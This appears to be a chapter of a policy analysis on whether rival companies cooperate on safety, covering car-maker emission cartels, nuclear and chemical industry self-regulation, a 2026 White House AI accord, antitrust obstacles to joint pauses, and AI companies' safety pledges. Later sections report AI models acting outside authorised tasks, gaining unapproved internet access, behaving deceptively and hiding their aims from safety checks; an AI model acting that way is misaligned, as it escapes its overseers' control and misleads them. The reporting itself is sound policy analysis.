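Companies' temptation to cheat also depends on what they have agreed to do. If a safeguard protects only outsiders, customers will not pay more for it. A company that promised to provide it can save money by quietly dropping it, so somebody has to check that the company keeps its promise. An agreement not to provide the safeguard needs little checking, because a company that broke it would bear the cost of the safeguard and win few customers. Companies may still want an agreement not to provide it, because regulators often require only what somebody has shown to be possible.

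### Car makers that held clean technology back

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. The companies shared their patents on the equipment free of charge, which removed most of the reward for inventing something better. The department also alleged that they had agreed that none would install it before the others.

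Events in California show what the companies could gain from this. State law required exhaust controls once officials had approved at least two working devices. According to the Justice Department, the car makers agreed to tell the state that they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from other manufacturers, and the car makers then fitted their own to the 1966 models.

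The companies settled the case later in 1969. They admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but they had to stop any joint effort to delay pollution controls and had to license their existing patents on the equipment without charge. They also accepted limits on joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Because of the settlement, no trial tested the government's allegations.

The European case is better established, because the companies admitted their part in it. Modern diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills,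 and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use.

In July 2021 the European Commission concluded that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

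The Commission also told the companies that it had been acceptable to standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. AI companies could probably also agree on a common format for a safety test. An understanding that none of them would go beyond that test would be much closer to what the Commission punished.

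These two cases show that a few dominant companies can cooperate for years to limit protection for the public. They cannot show how often this happens, because agreements that nobody reported or investigated leave no legal record.

### Nuclear operators that inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the US nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its first years in a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

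INPO sent teams of experienced staff, many of them from other utilities, to examine and rate each plant. The ratings were confidential, but the chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared. A bad rating could also raise a utility's insurance premiums.

Embarrassing executives in front of their peers did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had shown that it could close the plant.

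Emergency shutdowns fell from around seven a year at the average US reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

Most of the utilities also sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices and, unlike AI companies, did not compete with one another for customers. A utility that explained its mistakes to the others therefore lost no business, but an AI company that explained a new way to control its models might help a rival overtake it.

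### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association for chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles on pollution, accidents and communication with neighbours, and report on their own progress.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in a 2000 paper in the *Academy of Management Journal*, using pollution records from about 3,600 US plants between 1987 and 1996. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than comparable companies outside the programme, and the estimates suggest they did so more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of penalties. The association did not expel companies that ignored the principles, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit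 from the programme's reputation.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results in two papers published in 2013. They estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but lowered its accident rate by more than two thirds. Both estimates depend on assumptions about why companies joined. If the estimates are right, the chemical companies behaved like the reactor owners who bought pumps but not filters, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

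Chemical companies also had some reason to fear one another's accidents, because Bhopal had damaged the whole industry's reputation. That fear was enough to start a programme, but the nuclear utilities also had outside inspections, higher premiums for poor performers and a regulator that could close a plant. The number of companies mattered less, since more than fifty utilities took part in INPO, while four car makers were accused of delaying smog controls and three took part in the diesel cartel. Having few companies may make agreement easier, but it does not determine whether they agree on more safety or less.

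### The White House accord

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined. Some of those competitors are in China, so an agreement among American companies would not meet that condition.

The first joint commitment with the US government after those statements did not mention a pause. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

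- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems

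The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

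So far the accord looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. Each company arranges its own audit, so no common inspector compares the companies or tells their chief executives which one is doing worst. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. Still, the outside auditor and the board committee go beyond what the chemical companies accepted at first, and the regular meetings could produce stricter standards.

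The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan applied the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from getting ahead. Making the four layers law would not change this.

Audits could still reduce the danger in Gan's model by making safety research more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent as long as the companies kept the same speed. If they were free to speed up, it would fall only to 66 percent.

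These figures depend on the same invented scenario as the rest of Gan's results. The model also cannot represent an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and persuades the board to stop a release. The conclusion about speed follows from what the accord omits, so it is more reliable than the estimate of how much danger would remain.

### Which agreements competition law allows

Agreeing on speed could violate competition law, called antitrust law in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the motive, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

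Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that most joint safety work would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies could test one another's models or share reports of accidents with little legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only those already released. An agreement to keep prices high enough to pay for safety research would almost certainly be illegal. AI companies therefore cannot agree among themselves to copy the ceiling on deposit rates that Hellmann and colleagues favoured for banks.

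A joint pause is the hardest case, because a company that stops developing or releasing models limits its output. Felstead examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, developers stop work on similar models when one model shows dangerous abilities in a test.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
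| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to stop when any member's model fails | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Considerable, though a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None under antitrust law |

The version that binds nobody and the version that needs a government to act carry the least legal risk. A company that wants its rivals to commit themselves, but cannot get a law, can choose only between the two riskier versions.

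### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei raised this problem in an essay on September 12, 2026, which called for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman responded the same day by promising to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

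On September 18, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which lowers the value of a subscription. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

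The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not say that the safety concerns are false, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The weakest part of the case may be the evidence that an agreement exists. Felstead explains that courts do not usually find a conspiracy just because companies react to one another in similar ways. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything. The private work that OpenAI confirmed could matter more if it covered the pace of development and not only safety methods.

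Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses must pay three times the damage. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damage would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. They could afford that, but their lawyers might still advise them against further meetings.

### For and against an exemption

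Felstead argues for changing the law mainly because of this uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the department may decline to answer, and it can change its mind after approving a plan.

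An act of Congress would give more protection. A law on joint research already requires courts to apply the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for partners who register. In the example, that would be $240 million instead of $720 million. However, the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Another proposal would protect companies that exchange information about the risks of frontier models, as a 2015 law does for information about cyberattacks.

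Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that a court may weigh safety against lost competition at all, because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, an association of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument.

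Others question whether the companies need an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to develop AI could slow down for profit or for safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

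The smog case is a good reason to take that objection seriously. The car makers also agreed on when to introduce a technology and told officials what was technically possible. Their agreement delayed the safer product, while a pause in AI would delay the more dangerous one. A court or regulator could recognise this difference only with independent evidence about the danger, such as results from a test the companies did not control. An exemption limited to pauses triggered by an outside evaluator would be harder to abuse than one for safety conversations in general.

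The case for antitrust guidance is therefore stronger than the case for a broad exemption. Guidance could cover shared tests and accident reports, which are the least risky kinds of cooperation and probably the most common. A long pause would be safer as a legal requirement than as an agreement among companies, because companies would not break antitrust law by obeying it and a regulator could punish those that ignored it.

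An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where the Commission fined car makers for a purely technical agreement. It also would not ensure that companies kept an agreement. In Gan's model, a company that secretly breaks a common limit on speed still improves its chance of winning, so the others would need a way to detect the breach and respond in time.

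## The record of the AI companies themselves

AI companies that agreed to invest more in safety would need to know how much their rivals were spending on it, but at present they would have to guess. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish their yearly safety budgets, the number of safety staff they employ or the share of their computing power that goes to safety work. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as the companies' promises and delayed releases.

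### What outsiders can measure

The companies' other costs are better known than their safety spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The published accounts are consistent with safety work having used 1 percent of that (about $100 million) or 10 percent (about $1 billion).

Epoch AI has also estimated that about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI gave no separate figure for safety, and there is still no measurement to replace the 5 percent safety share assumed in Gan's race model.

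*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses published research as a substitute for data on safety spending. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model classified each item as safety work or not from its title. Comparisons between the companies are weak because a post on a company's website isn't equivalent to an entry in a long list of papers.

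Safety may also make up a larger share of a company's published research than of all its research, because companies keep commercially valuable work secret. Suppose a company finishes 20 safety projects and 80 projects on new capabilities. If it publishes all of its safety work but only a quarter of its capability work, half of its publications will be about safety. If it then publishes less of its capability work, that share will rise with no change in its safety work.

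Anthropic's filing shows roughly how much revenue it could lose by enforcing its own rules. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke the company's policies or terms of service provided between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be lenient. But some outside experts think much of the money came from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, so the figure overstates what it would give up purely to protect the public.

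### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment to devote a fixed share of resources to safety. In July 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

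Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research teams. In August 2024 a former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

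Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20 percent was based on the company's computing power in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year. If its computing power had grown at that rate, the promised amount would have fallen to about 7 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after three.

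OpenAI and its partner Microsoft still dominated the market in 2023, so rivalry is not an obvious explanation for the broken promise. OpenAI needed computing power for a very popular product, and a company with no close rival would have faced the same choice. The episode shows that a strong market position is not enough to protect a safety budget.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more careful than the other developer.

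OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40 percent. Criminals can use the rival's model, so much of OpenAI's extra protection is wasted. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its own protection to 60 percent. But if every careful company does the same, withdrawing the rival's model will no longer restore the old level of safety. In Polborn's model, too, the least restricted developer sets the level for the others.

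The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for a fixed set of tests, which computers can finish in hours, but it does not address problems that testers discover only after weeks of trying.

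Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Some of the old safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

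Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take over the frontier. TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic said in a June report that it would pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

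Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, so lack of money does not explain the change. Its stated reason fits the race models, in which a company is more careful when it has a secure lead. But in Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still reduces the danger somewhat, because its rivals then slow down too. The company would mainly be giving up its chance of winning.

California's SB 53 may also have played a part. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish. A firm promise to stop training is riskier for a company once a state can enforce it, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans. This is an inference from the timing, and Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason.

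Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies' explanations are fairly good evidence that rivalry weakens such pledges. A company has some reason to blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway, but the race models predict that companies will move in the same direction, as these four did.

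### When companies have held back

The same companies also gave up time and sales for safety in 2026. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

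The September pause might have been expensive, but it probably cost much less than the roughly $1.4 billion that OpenAI would have wasted by leaving all its research computing idle for 11 days. The pause covered only the most capable models, and the computers could do other work. The $1.4 billion estimate assumes that OpenAI's research computing tripled in each of the two years after 2024, which would bring its cost to about $45 billion in 2026, or $123 million a day.

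Incidents explain these pauses better than the other possible causes do. A failure came just before the September pause, and Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Profit may also have contributed, since businesses will not trust an agent that acts outside its task. Conviction seems less likely to be the main cause, because OpenAI's stated values did not change that summer.

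OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Those faults would bother paying customers as well as safety researchers, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The decision probably did not cause the later stall in OpenAI's revenue, which the poor reception of GPT-6.2 explains better.

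OpenAI's new rules could matter more than either pause because they apply to every future model. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must make an evidence-based case that a model is safe, and the model must pass review before employees can use it and before the public can. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand instead of afterwards. OpenAI may have followed that advice, though the September incident is the more obvious cause. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing releases.

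In April 2026, Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. In a review that month, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

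A company that far ahead can wait two months and still have most of its lead, so this case fits the theory that a secure leader is more careful. Other motives are just as plausible. The restriction brought Anthropic much publicity, and if criminals had used a famous model in a wave of attacks, investigators could probably have traced the damage to its maker. Anthropic might also have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone, since later in the year it was so short of computing power that it paid heavily to rent more at short notice. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction did not fully work.

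The clearest example of an AI company acting on conviction is Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its technology because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. No law required it to refuse. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

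Anthropic therefore accepted a commercial loss for its principles in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. This may be because a pause would put more at risk. A company that refuses a customer loses that customer's business and perhaps some others', but one that pauses could lose the leading position on which much of its value depends. In a winner-take-most market, a company can sincerely care about safety and still make only the sacrifices that do not threaten its position.

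### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic presents its commitment to safety as part of its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors can therefore give up profit for safety, but the legal form does not set a minimum amount they must give up.

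About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accident. In Shavell's terms, Anthropic told investors that it could be judgment-proof, because its assets and insurance might not cover the full harm.

Safety work may also be getting harder. Anthropic's models do a growing part of its research, including its safety research, and a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. Its models have also become better at hiding their aims from some safety techniques. According to Nolan, the company told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline as a result. If so, the same safety budget would buy less assurance each year.

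It is unclear how much weight these warnings deserve. The State of AI points out that a company can be sued over what it tells investors about its risks, so a filing should be more reliable than a speech. But that liability also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, because investors have little basis to complain later about a risk the company disclosed. A long list of risks is therefore poor evidence of how much Anthropic will spend to reduce them.

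Mowshowitz read the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. Safety appeared to investors partly as an asset, but also as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told them its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

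On the pace of development, the filing matches what Anthropic had said since February. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators without waiting for others but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Yet its business plan depends on using AI to speed up its own research. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) calls this combination a paradox. Coxon, a departing employee who had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, gave the Wall Street Journal a similar account. According to The State of AI, Coxon thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

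Using safety as a selling point could make a company more careful, because a company known for safety would lose more from a scandal. Its reputation therefore acts as a bond in Klein and Leffler's sense. But the bond encourages care only in what customers can observe. For example, they would notice if Claude helped a criminal in a famous case, but not if Anthropic halved a research project.

### The November statement

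On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety image to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. The organiser, a San Francisco non-profit, set out its case in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

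The signers include safety researchers, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they rarely agree about AI. Their differences make the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's view, but the signers may also want opposite remedies. A few also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

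In October, a campaigner for AI regulation asked Dario Amodei why anyone should trust Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which building AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for everyone.

There is some evidence for this defence, such as Altman's prompt promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. But imitation can also lower standards. OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its own promise, and by the summer the four leading American developers had all retreated. A race to the top works for measures that demand little of a company, such as admitting evaluators, but there is no sign yet that it works for a long delay.

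The charge that pledges were quietly weakened is largely correct, though "quietly" is unfair for a change that Kaplan discussed with TIME. The lobbying charge concerns several bills, including a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called one part, which would override some state laws, "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

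### How reviewers grade the companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three companies, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives xAI's. The table lists the grades alongside the companies' size and market position. Meta's revenue and staff numbers come from its results for 2025.

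| Company | Safety grade | Market position | Revenue | Staff | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Highest revenue of the specialist AI developers | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 5,300 | Founders and a trust |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Second, after losing the lead in 2026 | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4,500 or more | A non-profit foundation |
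| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gaining ground, inside a very large company | $403 billion a year (all of Alphabet) | 190,820 (all of Alphabet) | Alphabet |
| Meta | Fourth place | Earns most of its money from advertising | $201 billion in 2025 | About 79,000 | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Behind the leaders | No separate figure | No separate figure | SpaceX, run by Elon Musk |

Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed the November statement, and the institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. These judgements are compatible because the most careful company can still fall far short of what the reviewers consider safe. No company scored above C- for its plans to control the most extreme risks.

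These grades measure conduct only roughly. Reviewers relied on published documents and companies' survey answers, so a company that publishes more about its safety work may score better than one that does the same work in private. They stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1. They also warned that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' behaviour.

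A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), instead tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. This is useful to a customer choosing a model, but a company could do well on the test and still rush its releases or fail to protect its computers from thieves.

### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

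The table does not show why some companies have better grades than others. Anthropic has the highest revenue of the specialist developers and the best grade, which might suggest that revenue funds safety work, but Meta earns far more than Anthropic and ranks fourth. Anthropic also differs from xAI in its founders' aims, its legal purpose and its customers, and any of these could account for the two-point gap in their grades. To separate the effect of revenue from that of mission, a researcher would need a company with Anthropic's revenue and xAI's mission, and no such company exists.

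There are too few companies for statistics to help. To pass the usual test for statistical significance, a correlation between market position and safety grade would have to exceed 0.88 with five companies, or 0.67 with all nine. Even a correlation that strong would not identify the cause, because five companies can differ in profit, number of staff, ownership and mission all at once. Four such characteristics are generally enough to fit any five grades perfectly, even random ones.

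The five companies are also connected, so they aren't independent cases. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. Fried reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $3.1 billion a month for computing. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and each company's leaders respond to what the others promise. When OpenAI matches an Anthropic commitment, the table has two examples of it, but OpenAI's decision wasn't independent of Anthropic's.

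A small workforce does not by itself determine how careful a company is, since specialist developers hold both the best and the worst grades. Strict regulation does not guarantee a good grade either. The European Union has the most extensive AI law, yet the French developer Mistral came last.

Following one company over time removes some of these differences. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the institute's summer 2025 index and 2.66 a year later, while its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold. This is evidence against the idea that more revenue automatically brings more safety, but it is weak because reviewers may expect more of companies as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue in the spring of 2026 and then became more cautious, whereas many race models predict that a company that falls behind will cut corners. But OpenAI also had a series of embarrassing incidents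 in those months, which may explain some of its caution.

Growing government involvement will make later comparisons even harder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. One of three serious bills in Congress would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this is in effect the administration's current approach. If a company hires an auditor in December, outsiders will learn little from that about what it would have done by choice.

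In September OpenAI, one of the leading companies, paused its most advanced work for 11 days. The pause came closer than anything else to an experiment, because rivals could use the time either to test their own models for longer or to catch up. The companies do not routinely publish how many days they spend testing each model, so outsiders cannot tell which the rivals did.
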